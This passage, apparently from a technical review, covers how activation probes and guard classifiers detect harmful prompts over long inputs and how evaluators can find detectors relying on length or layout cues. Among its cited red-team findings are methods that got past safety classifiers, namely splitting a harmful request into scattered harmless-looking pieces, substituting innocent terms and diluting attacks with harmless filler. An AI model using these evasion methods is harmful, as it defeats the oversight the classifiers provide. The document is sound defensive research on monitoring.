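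The designs also differ in more than their pooling. For example, the moving-average probe is linear, while the rolling-window probe first passes each activation through a small neural network. Rolling-window probes with 20 heads allow a closer comparison of pooling methods. With window pooling at test time, they missed 5.2 percent of long attacks and flagged 1.0 percent of long harmless inputs, while with maximum pooling they missed 0.0 percent of the attacks and flagged 6.5 percent of the harmless inputs.

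A stricter threshold removed many of the false alarms on long inputs but missed more short attacks. In a second analysis, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a fifth of their original weight when choosing thresholds. The maximum-based probe trained with attention pooling then flagged 3.8 percent of long harmless inputs instead of 44.0 percent, and still missed only 2.2 percent of long attacks. But it missed 24.1 percent of short attacks, up from 8.4 percent. The new weighting may also have selected a different trained copy of the probe. The probe probably missed more short attacks because short inputs have fewer tokens and therefore lower maximum scores, so a threshold high enough for long inputs is too high for short ones. Separate thresholds for different lengths might help, but the study did not test them.

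Training on long inputs also worked. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.3 percent of long attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of long harmless inputs, so attention pooling can handle a million tokens if the probe learns to give harmful tokens a large enough lead over harmless ones. But training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for long inputs do not fit in the processors' memory. The two error rates do not correspond to whole numbers out of 231 and 812, so the researchers probably tested this probe on a different sample.

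Kramár and colleagues also searched through about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the better versions. The best design uses both the highest and the lowest values across the input. It missed 4.8 percent of long attacks and flagged 1.7 percent of long harmless inputs. The researchers describe it as trained only on short inputs, but the search used error rates on long inputs as feedback, so the result does not show that developers can find such a design without long data.

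General models prompted with a written instruction also process the whole input. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1 percent of the long attacks and flagged 0.7 percent of the long harmless inputs. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.4 percent of the attacks, and the smaller Flash Lite missed 55.4 percent. The selected probe missed seven fewer attacks than Flash, but that difference could be due to chance. The probe's cost was a tiny fraction of Flash's.

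Better pooling helped mainly with long inputs. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attacks as narratives, the selected probe missed 42 percent of them, almost as many as the ordinary attention probe, which missed 43 percent.

### Why more checks mean more false alarms

Taking the maximum raises false alarms, as splitting a document into segments does, because each extra part is another chance of a false alarm. Chen and colleagues' longest inputs contain 128 segments of 256 words. If a guard wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, it would flag about 12 percent of harmless inputs of that length (1 − 0.999¹²⁸).

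To keep the false-positive rate for the whole input at 0.1 percent, the guard could flag only about one harmless segment in 128,000. If the scores of harmless segments follow a normal distribution, the threshold would have to rise from 3.1 to 4.3 standard deviations above their average. If harmful segments score 4 standard deviations higher on average, with the same spread, the guard would catch 37 percent of harmful segments instead of 82 percent. Filler thus makes harm harder to detect even with maximum pooling, because it adds harmless scores that the harmful one has to exceed.

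The mean does far worse on such an input, but far better when weak evidence of harm runs through the whole text. The table shows how much each rule would catch under the same assumptions, with thresholds that flag 0.1 percent of harmless inputs:

| Input of 128 segments | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One segment scores 4 standard deviations higher | 0.3% | 37% |
| Every segment scores 0.5 standard deviations higher | 99% | 0.9% |

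No pooling rule is therefore best for every kind of input. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared maximum and mean pooling on another task, detecting false statements in model-written answers about 740 tokens long. Maximum pooling did significantly better than mean pooling with one language model and matched it with another. Both rules did better than probes that read a single fixed position.

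The 12 percent figure assumes that false alarms on different segments are independent, but neighbouring segments usually share a subject and a style, so a guard that wrongly flags one is more likely to flag the next. If the 128 segments formed eight groups and the guard always gave every segment in a group the same verdict, it would have only eight independent chances of a false alarm, and the rate would be 0.8 percent. If it always gave all 128 the same verdict, the rate would be 0.1 percent.

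Correlation lowers the share of documents with a false alarm, but it concentrates the false alarms in certain kinds of document. A guard that reacts to security vocabulary might clear almost every novel and contract yet flag nearly every security manual. An operator who measured only the overall rate could miss how often the guard wrongly flags one group of users.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report data from the AI company Reflection AI. Their probe monitors long sessions in which a model uses tools, and it flags a session if any part scores above the threshold. Among harmless sessions, it flagged 0.80 percent of individual parts and 5.44 percent of whole sessions. The published rates imply about 13 parts per harmless session, so if errors were independent, the probe would have flagged up to about 10 percent of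 these sessions. The lower observed rate suggests that errors cluster within sessions, although some of the gap could arise because some sessions have many more parts than others.

A guard that checks a reply while the model is still writing it has the same problem. *SentGuard* (2026) tests a guard after every sentence and counts a harmless reply as a false positive if the guard flags it at any point. This is stricter than judging only the finished reply, but it is the right measure for operators who stop a reply at the first flag.

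### Sending doubtful inputs to a second classifier

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using two thresholds. The system lets through inputs that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Flash. Sending about 8 percent of inputs to Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper setting also had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every input. The uncertainty ranges for most of these combinations overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

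The second classifier can correct the first stage's mistakes only on inputs that the first stage flags. If a first-stage probe averages over tokens and gives a diluted attack a very low score, the system lets the attack through without running the better classifier. The first stage's pooling method therefore still matters, and a first stage that flags somewhat too much is safer than one that misses long attacks.

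Other developers use similar designs. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent of the size of the monitored model, and they suggest using such probes as a first stage. Kramár and colleagues credit this team with the moving-average probe. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that scores every token and can send flagged content to a separate reasoning model.

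In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues tested a full system of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month, without letting it block anything. A probe sent 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combined the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The system would have refused 0.05 percent of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe had sent on. It needed about a fortieth of the computation required to run an earlier classifier on everything. Combining the two methods also helps because probes and text classifiers tend to make different mistakes. On a set of attempted jailbreaks, the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, and averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's stopped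 more attacks than using either alone.

### Which tokens a probe learns from

Pooling also affects training. Developers usually have one label for a whole exchange of prompt and reply, although most tokens in a harmful exchange may be harmless. If training applies the label "harmful" to every token equally, it raises the scores of the harmless tokens. If a harmless opening appears in equal numbers of harmful and harmless exchanges, the best prediction for it would then be a 50 percent chance of harm.

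To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues changed two things in training. They averaged the probe's raw scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one stray high score would matter less. They then weighted the loss at each position by the smoothed score z there:

loss = w₁ × ℓ₁ + … + wₙ × ℓₙ, with wₜ = exp(zₜ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction. If an exchange has ten positions, nine with a score of −3 and one with a score of +2, the high-scoring position gets 94 percent of the weight.

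| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with these weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.76 | 0.29 |
| Harmless | 0.26 | 2.01 |

With equal weights, the probe is penalized heavily on the harmful exchange for its low scores on the nine other positions, even if those are harmless. The new weights remove most of that penalty. On the harmless exchange, they raise the total loss almost eightfold, and nearly all of it now comes from the one high score. That is appropriate because one flag is enough to stop a reply.

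Each change made the probe more robust on a test of about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to jailbreak a model, and using both worked best. With activations from all of the model's layers, the probe let about 1.4 percent of the attacks succeed, almost as few as the Haiku classifier, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The researchers cut the test exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the test does not show how the probe would handle inputs as long as those in the Gemini study.

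Alfano and colleagues went further and labelled individual parts of a session, such as a request or an action. A language model chose the boundaries and assigned the labels. To see whether this helped, they trained pairs of otherwise identical probes, one with a label for each part and one with a single label per session. They measured accuracy at false positive rates of up to 10 percent, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One pair had these results, and the other two pairs showed the same pattern:

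| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful replies or actions | Finding harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each part | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| One for each session | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

Labels for each part of a session helped the probe locate harm, but they didn't help it detect whether the session contained any. An operator who only wants to flag sessions for review may not need these labels, but they are necessary for stopping a harmful action while letting the rest of the session continue.

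The same study compared ways of combining tokens in probes trained on long sessions, with a median length of about 19,000 tokens. The researchers' own design is recurrent, which means that it updates a running memory at each token, much like a moving average that learns how quickly to change. Another version scores each token without any memory, and a third uses attention pooling over everything so far. They set thresholds to flag at most 5 percent of harmless validation sessions:

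| Probe | Harmful parts caught | Harmless parts flagged | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| No memory | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Attention | 88.4% | 16.7% | 93.0% | 6.0% |

The three designs were almost equally good at identifying harmful sessions. This fits the Gemini result that attention pooling can work on long inputs if the training data include them. The designs differed more in finding the harmful parts of a session, and attention pooling flagged many more harmless parts. Most of the recurrent probe's false alarms on parts came from sessions that did contain harm. When the researchers looked at some of these false alarms, many appeared to be harmful content that the labelling model had missed.

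The recurrent probe also flagged only 0.56 percent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, while attention pooling flagged 1.62 percent. Some of these sessions were a million tokens long.

### Comparing like with like in length

Pooling was only part of the problem for the detector that Ronchetti tested, which compares a prompt's activations with those of 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples. It failed on long prompts largely because its examples were all short. Ronchetti tried several remedies that need no training. The table shows how often a random harmful prompt of over 1,000 tokens scored higher than a random harmless one, averaged over two small models:

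| Reference examples | Activations compared | Harmful prompt scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Short only | Last token | 55% |
| Short and long in one set | Last token | 67% |
| Separate set of long examples | Last token | 72% |
| Separate set of long examples | Every 256th token | 83% |

Separate sets worked better than a mixed one. The detector rescales activations by the average and spread of its reference set, and a mixed set averages over two different groups. Mixing also made a fuller version of the detector slightly worse on short prompts, while separate sets left its results there unchanged. Choosing a set takes no noticeable time because the detector only counts the tokens. Each set contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, so choosing a set by length does not itself make long prompts look more harmful.

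In the last row, the detector compares the activations at every 256th token with the reference set and averages the two highest scores. Ronchetti attributes the improvement to less dilution. But the harmful content ran throughout these long prompts, and each reading reflects all the text up to that point, so some of the gain may come from combining several noisy readings rather than from less dilution. Using only the highest score gave 81.5 percent instead of 82.8, too small a difference to favour either rule.

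The same remedy did not help when the detector had to decide whether an answer agreed with a long passage. When it read every 256th token, its score fell from 61 to 56 percent, where 50 is chance. The answer came at the end, so the earlier readings were taken before there was an answer to check.

### Harm that appears only when parts are read together

Every pooling rule in this section assumes that at least some part of a harmful text looks harmful by itself. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that violate this assumption. Some attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and scattered them through a longer text. Others had the model replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so that its reply looked harmless to anyone who had not read the prompt. Anthropic's earlier system was vulnerable because one classifier read only the prompt and another read only the reply.

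If every piece of an attack scores −2, like ordinary text, then the mean, the maximum and every window average are also −2, and no threshold can separate the attack from ordinary text. Splitting a long input into segments, as Chen and colleagues did, can make such an attack harder to detect because the guard never processes two distant pieces together. Their procedure partly avoids this by first running the guard on the whole input, although harmless filler can still dilute that score.

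Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that first checks the prompt, then reads the prompt and reply together as the reply is generated. They expected this to help because the model often has to reassemble the hidden request in its reply, which makes the request easier to recognise. A classifier that has read the prompt can also work out what a substituted term means.

Paid attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts on the earlier system and 2 in about 226,000 attempts on the new one. The rate fell by about half, from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts. But with so few weaknesses, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the new system about one time in four. The two systems also protected different Claude models, and the new one used a larger classifier to check replies. The new system required about 50 percent more computation,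 which is partly why the researchers then developed the probe-based system, which needs less. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on that system, which also reads the whole exchange.

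## How can an evaluator find out that a detector relies on a surface cue?

Most developers test a detector on examples set aside at random from their own data, where a surface cue predicts the label as well as it did in training. An evaluator needs examples in which the cue predicts the wrong label.

### Why a random split hides the problem

If a developer pools several datasets, shuffles the prompts, trains on four fifths of them and tests on the rest, each dataset supplies both training and test examples with the same headers, templates and typical length. A detector that relies on these cues can therefore still score well on the test. Five-fold cross-validation has the same weakness because it repeats this procedure with a different fifth as the test set each time.

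In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) pooled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, of which 47 percent were harmful requests, jailbreaks or prompt injections. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts, five only harmless ones, and six both. The published label shares imply that a classifier could get about 90 percent of these prompts right by recognising which dataset each came from and giving that dataset's more common label, but this method would not work on prompts from other sources.

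The datasets are also easy to recognise. Fomin trained a classifier on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 89.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for random guessing. Accuracy rose to 96.6 percent with features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that converts activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, where each number ideally represents one recognisable concept.

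### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the evaluator trains the detector on all datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every dataset. Fomin did this with activation probes and compared the results using AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve:

AUC = share of harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher

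Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. The main probe, built on Llama 3.1 8B, had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on left-out datasets. This means it misranked about one in 250 positive-negative pairs in the first test and about one in 11 in the second. Across four language models, the AUC was 0.080 to 0.165 lower on left-out datasets than in cross-validation.

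For six datasets, Fomin also compared accuracy on the dataset's official test set, after training on the same dataset, with accuracy when the whole dataset was left out:

| Dataset | Contents | Same dataset in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron | Ordinary e-mails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
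| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little. Deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts.

The gap can't come only from datasets with a single label, because accuracy also fell on datasets that contain both. About half of the Jayavibhav prompts are malicious, so recognising the dataset doesn't reveal the label, yet accuracy fell by 25 points when Fomin left it out of training. The average drop over five mixed datasets was 12.5 points; Fomin excluded a sixth because 95 percent of its prompts are malicious. The probe may also have learned patterns of wording within each dataset, such as a template that only the attacks share. But datasets can differ in their labelling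 rules and in the attacks they cover, and either difference would lower accuracy on a left-out dataset even if the probe used no surface cue.

Some of the pooled gap may arise because the 0.912 combines scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.3 from one may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset. Differences in scoring can't explain the whole gap, because the AUC on one left-out dataset was only 0.655 even when Fomin compared prompts only within that dataset.

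Leaving out a dataset can also create a misleading cue. When Fomin left the Enron e-mails out of training, the probe wrongly flagged 17.4 percent of them, compared with 0.8 percent in the ordinary test. The remaining training data still included nearly 10,000 e-mails from a prompt-injection contest, all of them attacks, so the layout of an e-mail became much stronger evidence of an attack. That probably caused some of the false alarms. If so, the 17.4 percent figure overstates how often a detector trained on all the datasets would flag ordinary e-mails.

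The test can also be too easy. Leaving out only AdvBench, for example, keeps similar requests from HarmBench in the training data. When Fomin withheld both, accuracy on them fell from 71 to 45 percent. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) withheld one type of jailbreak at a time and concluded that detection would probably drop for some new types, depending on how closely they resemble known ones.

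### Which features depend on one dataset?

Fomin also looked for the individual features behind the gap. In a linear probe, each feature j has a weight w, and the evaluator can compare its weight after training on all the data with its weight after leaving out each dataset i:

retention of feature j = lowest value, over all i, of (weight of j without dataset i) / (weight of j with all datasets)

Suppose two features each have a weight of 2.0 when the probe learns from all of three datasets:

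| Feature | Without A | Without B | Without C | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to ignore earlier instructions | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Subject line of an e-mail | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The weight of the subject line comes almost entirely from dataset C. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was at most 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts in Llama (28 percent) and 22 of 50 in Gemma 3 27B (44 percent). The Llama figure depends heavily on the cutoff, falling to 14 percent at 0.3 and rising to 56 percent at 0.7.

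A feature can have low retention without being spurious. If only one dataset contains attacks hidden in the output of software tools, a feature that correctly identifies those attacks will lose much of its weight without that dataset. An evaluator still has to read the texts that activate the feature.

Removing the 14 Llama features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried similar information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these 14 features caused the gap.

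Seven standard remedies didn't close it either:

| Remedy | Change in average accuracy on left-out datasets |
|---|---|
| Train the detector so that a second classifier can't identify the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
| Weight datasets by the inverse of their size | −1.0 points |
| Weight datasets by the inverse square root of their size | −0.5 points |
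| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 points |
| Balance harmful and harmless examples | −0.1 to 0.0 points |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma only) | +0.7 points |

Removing the directions that identify the dataset lowered performance by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions lowered it by 0.02, so the probe used some of the same directions to recognise attacks. This overlap is hard to avoid when each type of attack comes from its own dataset, because information about the dataset is then also information about the attack. Removing the directions raised accuracy by 21 points on one collection of e-mail attacks and lowered it by 34 points on attacks in tool outputs. Fomin did not try every setting, so better-tuned versions of these remedies might do somewhat better.

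### Searching for cues automatically

Testing a detector on a dataset left out of its training can reveal a problem without identifying the cue. *UNMASK*, by Ravuru and Srivastava, searches for specific cues and then edits them out of texts to test whether a classifier relies on them.

GPT-4o first reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes patterns that might correlate with a label. Its instructions list particular words, text length, number of sentences, share of capitalised words and similar properties as examples. It writes each pattern as a one-line program that returns true or false, for example by checking whether a text has more than 300 words. It produced 1,695 candidates from 5,000 Civil Comments examples, and 223 remained after the researchers merged duplicates and dropped faulty programs.

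Statistical tests then select the patterns that predict a label. The main measure is the odds ratio:

odds ratio = (odds of the label when the pattern is present) / (odds of the label when it is absent)

If 60 percent of comments with a pattern are toxic, compared with 40 percent of comments without it, the odds ratio is (0.6/0.4) / (0.4/0.6) = 2.25. A pattern must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in two separate parts of the data, and the method keeps the ten patterns with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision.

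Next comes a check on the classifier itself. For a pattern associated with toxicity, the researchers test whether the classifier wrongly flags harmless comments more often when the pattern is present. If it does, GPT-4o rewrites comments to remove the pattern while keeping the label the same. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks the label. The researchers then measure:

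effect = probability of "toxic" after the edit − probability before it

They conclude that the classifier uses the pattern if the probability falls by more than 3 points on average and the fall is statistically significant. On Civil Comments, two small models, BERT and RoBERTa, passed this test for all ten patterns. These are the average falls for six of them:

| Pattern | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
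| Insults such as "idiot" | 67 points | 66 points |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | 52 points | 51 points |
| Terms for sexual orientation | 49 points | 48 points |
| Religious keywords | 43 points | 43 points |
| Frequent use of "you" | 40 points | 40 points |
| Interjections | 24 points | 28 points |

These figures overstate the effect of each pattern because an edit usually removed all of the patterns in a comment at once. Some of the 40 points for "you" may come from deleting an insult in the same comment. In a stricter test on BERT, each edit removed only one pattern, and all of the ten patterns except interjections still had a significant effect.

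It is also debatable whether an insult is a spurious cue. A reviewer checked 50 of the edited comments and found that 49 had kept their label, but an edit can make a toxic comment milder without making it harmless, and a lower score would then be reasonable. As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the method on film reviews, where words such as "superb" strongly predict a positive label. Replacing those words without changing the opinion moved the classifier's probability by less than one point on average, so the method doesn't report every predictive word as a shortcut.

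None of the ten Civil Comments patterns concerned length. This is only weak evidence that the classifiers ignored length, since the method kept just ten patterns and a weaker length cue could have ranked lower. The method did find a length cue in a dataset of sentence pairs, where one label was more common when the second sentence was over 1.5 times as long as the first. Removing that difference lowered the probability of the label by 11 points. One run on that dataset cost about $10. The method finds only cues that fit into a short program, which excludes most differences of topic or style.

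### Start with length and layout alone

An evaluator who suspects a particular cue can begin an audit without running the detector. The evaluator counts the words, lines, bullet points, code blocks and headers in each text, trains a small classifier on these counts, and tests it on the examples used to evaluate the detector. If the counts alone predict the label well, a high detector score on those examples is little evidence that the detector responds to harmful content. Wang and colleagues' word-count classifier served the same purpose for activation probes.

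*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a baseline among its checks for activation probes. In a test that varied the conversation's persona, reply length alone reached an AUC of 0.995 for Llama and between 0.64 and 0.71 for the other models. Among the four instruction-tuned models, only Mistral's probe beat its length baseline, by 2.5 points. Without the baseline, the probes would have seemed clearly better than the other method in that test.

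A strong length-only baseline shows that a classifier can do well on the dataset without reading the text, but it doesn't prove that the detector works that way. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this distinction on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A model given only the second sentence was right 70 percent of the time, so the dataset clearly had a flaw. A model given both was right 91 percent of the time.

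The researchers then took examples that a simple model could solve from surface patterns and rewrote the first sentence to change the correct answer. A model that ignored the first sentence would repeat its old answer and get nearly all of these wrong. The model trained on both sentences got about 73 percent right on average, but only 42 percent for one type of change. It had learned to use the first sentence despite the flaw in its training data. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some models do rely on such flaws, depending on the task and the data.

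*UNMASK* also found that BERT used three patterns in the sentence-pair data that RoBERTa, trained on the same examples, did not. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10, had no significant effect on either model, but that test used only 27 edited pairs and could easily have missed a real effect.

A baseline's poor accuracy doesn't show that a dataset is free of surface cues either. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) hid labels in pairs of code words, so that neither word alone predicted the label but the two together determined it. Length and layout could combine in the same way. Suppose harmful prompts are either long with bullet points or short without them, and harmless prompts are either long without bullet points or short with them. If all four types are equally common, neither length nor bullet points alone predicts the label,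 but together they predict it perfectly. The baseline should therefore use all the counts at once and be able to learn combinations, as a decision tree can. A tree also helps when the shortest and longest prompts in a collection are harmful, a pattern that a single length cutoff would miss.

Some cues that seem to concern meaning are really length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counted hedging words such as "maybe" in a model's solutions to mathematics problems and used the count as a signal of whether the answer was right. The AUC was 0.807. Longer solutions contain more of every word, so the researchers removed the part of the count that length predicts:

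adjusted count = count − (a + b × length)

Here a and b describe the straight line that best fits the counts. The AUC of the adjusted count was 0.474, slightly worse than guessing.

An evaluator can remove the effect of length from a detector's scores or activations and test the detector again. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a probe for dubious claims about research methods had an average AUC of 0.92 on subjects absent from its training data, and 0.79 after the researchers removed length from the activations. The probe must therefore have used more than a simple effect of length. The drop of 0.13 is harder to interpret, because the adjustment also removes any real evidence correlated with length.

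### Compare errors in bands of length

The next step is to run the detector, sort the test texts by length and calculate unsafe recall and the false positive rate separately in each band. The combination of the two rates narrows down the possible causes:

| Unsafe recall as texts get longer | False positive rate as texts get longer | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The detector treats length as a sign of harm, or takes the highest of many scores |
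| Falls | Falls | The detector treats length as a sign of harmlessness, or harmless text dilutes the harm |
| Falls | Rises | The detector handles long texts badly in general |

Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute for recall and false positive rate because the share of harmful texts may differ between bands. A detector with 95 percent recall and a 20 percent false positive rate is 87 percent accurate in a band where 45 percent of texts are harmful, and 91 percent accurate in a band where 70 percent are.

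When an evaluator tests a detector separately on texts of different lengths, the groups of long texts often contain too few examples for a precise estimate. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared two detectors of invented content across bands of output length. When the data was split into quarters by length, the better detector had an AUC of 0.955 to 0.980 in each quarter, with margins of error of about 0.02. In the longest tenth, its AUC was 0.865, and the margin of error was 0.08 because that band had only 31 examples. An evaluator who sees no false alarms on 30 long harmless texts can't rule out a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10 percent.

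Grouping test prompts by length cannot establish what causes a detector's errors. If the long prompts are mostly contracts or code and the short ones are mostly questions, a detector that reacts to legal vocabulary will seem to react to length.

### Change one feature at a time

Matched pairs can test whether a surface cue changes a detector's verdict, because both texts in a pair have the same content. For layout, the evaluator can present the same text with and without bullet points, an e-mail header or role markers. The pairs should include harmless texts as well as harmful ones, because a change may make a detector flag fewer of both, as storytelling did with three of the safety judges that Eiras and colleagues tested.

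Length is harder to isolate because an evaluator can't lengthen a text without adding words. An evaluator can add several unrelated kinds of harmless filler and check whether they have similar effects. Repeating the original passage, as Chen and colleagues did with guard models, helps separate the effect of length from the effect of diluting the passage with other text.

An evaluator can test whether a phrase's content affects a detector by comparing the phrase with neutral text of similar length. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added instructions after each prompt before a probe read the activations. Asking the model to classify the prompt as malicious or benign raised the average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama and 3.2 on Gemma. Off-topic text lowered it by 0.1 points on Llama but raised it by 1.3 on Gemma, so some of Gemma's improvement came from simply adding text.

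The evaluator should count changed verdicts in both directions, as in the tests of added disclaimers and refusals. The evaluator should also compare raw scores where possible, because a header may lower every score without pushing any below the threshold. The same drop could make the detector miss harmful texts that score closer to the threshold.

Matched pairs reveal only the cues that the evaluator thought to vary.

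### Test on new sources

Testing a detector on datasets left out of its training can expose cues that nobody listed in advance, but the harmless examples need to come from new sources too. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a detector of harmful prompts, was tested on new collections of harmful prompts, but the harmless prompts for both training and testing came from AlpacaEval. A detector that had learned to treat AlpacaEval's style as a sign of harmlessness could do well on that test.

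An evaluator should also include difficult harmless examples. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) found that harmful prompts became harder to distinguish from harmless ones when the researchers replaced routine requests with harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, many of which touch on sensitive subjects. This may have happened more because the task was harder than because the detector had relied on a surface cue.

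AUC can't be computed on a dataset with only harmful prompts, so David and Fomin compared the harmful prompts from each left-out dataset with one shared pool of harmless prompts. But the harmful and harmless prompts then come from different sources again, so a difference in length or style between the sources can still raise the AUC. The length-only baseline is worth repeating on this comparison.

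Evaluators should report results for each dataset alongside any average. When David and Fomin added an instruction to read the prompt carefully, Llama's average AUC fell by only 0.4 points, but its AUC rose from 81 to 88 on HarmBench and fell from 83 to 63 on Mosscap.

All versions of a request should be kept together, in either the training data or the test data. In the original tests for *Latent Safety Probes*, the same requests could appear in both, and some prompts had item numbers that correlated with the label. Li, Yang and colleagues later corrected the numbering, kept all copies of a request together and trained new probes. The new probe for Llama predicted unsafe replies with an AUC of 0.983, so it could do the task without either shortcut.

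An outside evaluator usually can't retrain a commercial detector and may not know its training data. Newly written or collected examples are then the best substitute for a left-out dataset, since the developer can't have trained on them.

### Repeat the scoring and the training

Before interpreting matched pairs, the evaluator should score unchanged texts several times to see how many verdicts change by chance. The share can be large for some language model judges. Many small classifiers give the same score every time, so they need only one run.

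Even when a detector's scores are identical, the finding may not hold for another copy of the detector. Ravuru and Srivastava trained three copies of BERT with the same method for reducing reliance on words shared between two sentences. The copies differed only in their random starting points, but they scored 37, 51 and 75 percent on the test of that cue. To judge a training method rather than one finished detector, an evaluator has to train several copies.

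## Which training data designs remove these cues, and which create new ones?

If an audit shows that a detector relies on length or layout, its developer can remove, add or rewrite training examples until the cue is equally common among harmful and harmless ones. The cue's likelihood ratio is then 1, so it no longer predicts the label. But new or rewritten examples have their own style, source and layout, which can become new cues.

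### Matching length and format across labels

Developers often balance the number of harmful and harmless examples, but this does not balance their lengths. Of the 1,000 prompts in the earlier worked example, half were harmful and half harmless, yet long prompts were eight times as common among the harmful ones.

*SafeThinker* (2026) uses a near-balanced training set of 6,000 harmless and 4,950 harmful examples. All the harmless examples come from two general collections of instructions and conversations, and all the harmful ones from a third. A classifier could therefore get every label right by recognising the source. *SafeSpec* (2026) reaches a strict one-to-one ratio by discarding examples from the larger class. Discarding at random leaves the likelihood ratio of length unchanged, because it removes long and short examples at the same rate.

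*AprielGuard* (2025) gives more detail about the data behind a guard model:

| Type of example | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack style, single prompt | 45,071 | 7,594 | 86% |
| Attack style, conversation | 26,901 | 13,482 | 67% |
| Ordinary style, single prompt | 40,244 | 74,706 | 35% |
| Ordinary style, conversation | 18,980 | 100,736 | 16% |

In both styles, the odds of harm are about three times as high for a single prompt as for a conversation. Conversations are usually longer, so a guard trained on these data could learn that long inputs are safer. The counts do not include length, although the training examples are up to 32,000 tokens long.

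Few guard datasets match length across labels or report it by label, and none of these three descriptions mentions either. The clearest example of matching is still the 2018 toxicity study by Dixon and colleagues. Chen and colleagues came close to matching length in their test set by sampling up to 50 passages for each combination of length, label, and text type (prompt or reply).

Matching the mix of lengths across labels means discarding or adding many prompts. The worked example had 400 long and 100 short harmful prompts, and 50 long and 450 short harmless ones. If the developer discards prompts until both labels have the same mix, only 50 long and 100 short prompts remain for each label, or 300 of the original 1,000, and 350 of the 400 long harmful prompts are lost. Matching without discarding any would require adding 350 long harmless prompts and 350 short harmful ones. Giving existing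 examples more weight takes less work, but it did not improve detection across datasets in Fomin's tests.

Added prompts can introduce a new cue if the harmful and harmless ones come from different sources. For example, if the long harmless texts are encyclopedia articles and the short harmful ones are commands from AdvBench, the classifier can learn to tell encyclopedia articles from commands. It's safer to take harmful and harmless examples from the same source, or to write the missing examples of both in the same way.

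Matching length and layout separately can also leave a combination of the two that predicts the label. To prevent this, a developer needs both labels in every combination. Five length bands and four layouts make 20 combinations, so 1,000 prompts would average only 25 per label in each.

### Harmless prompts written like jailbreaks

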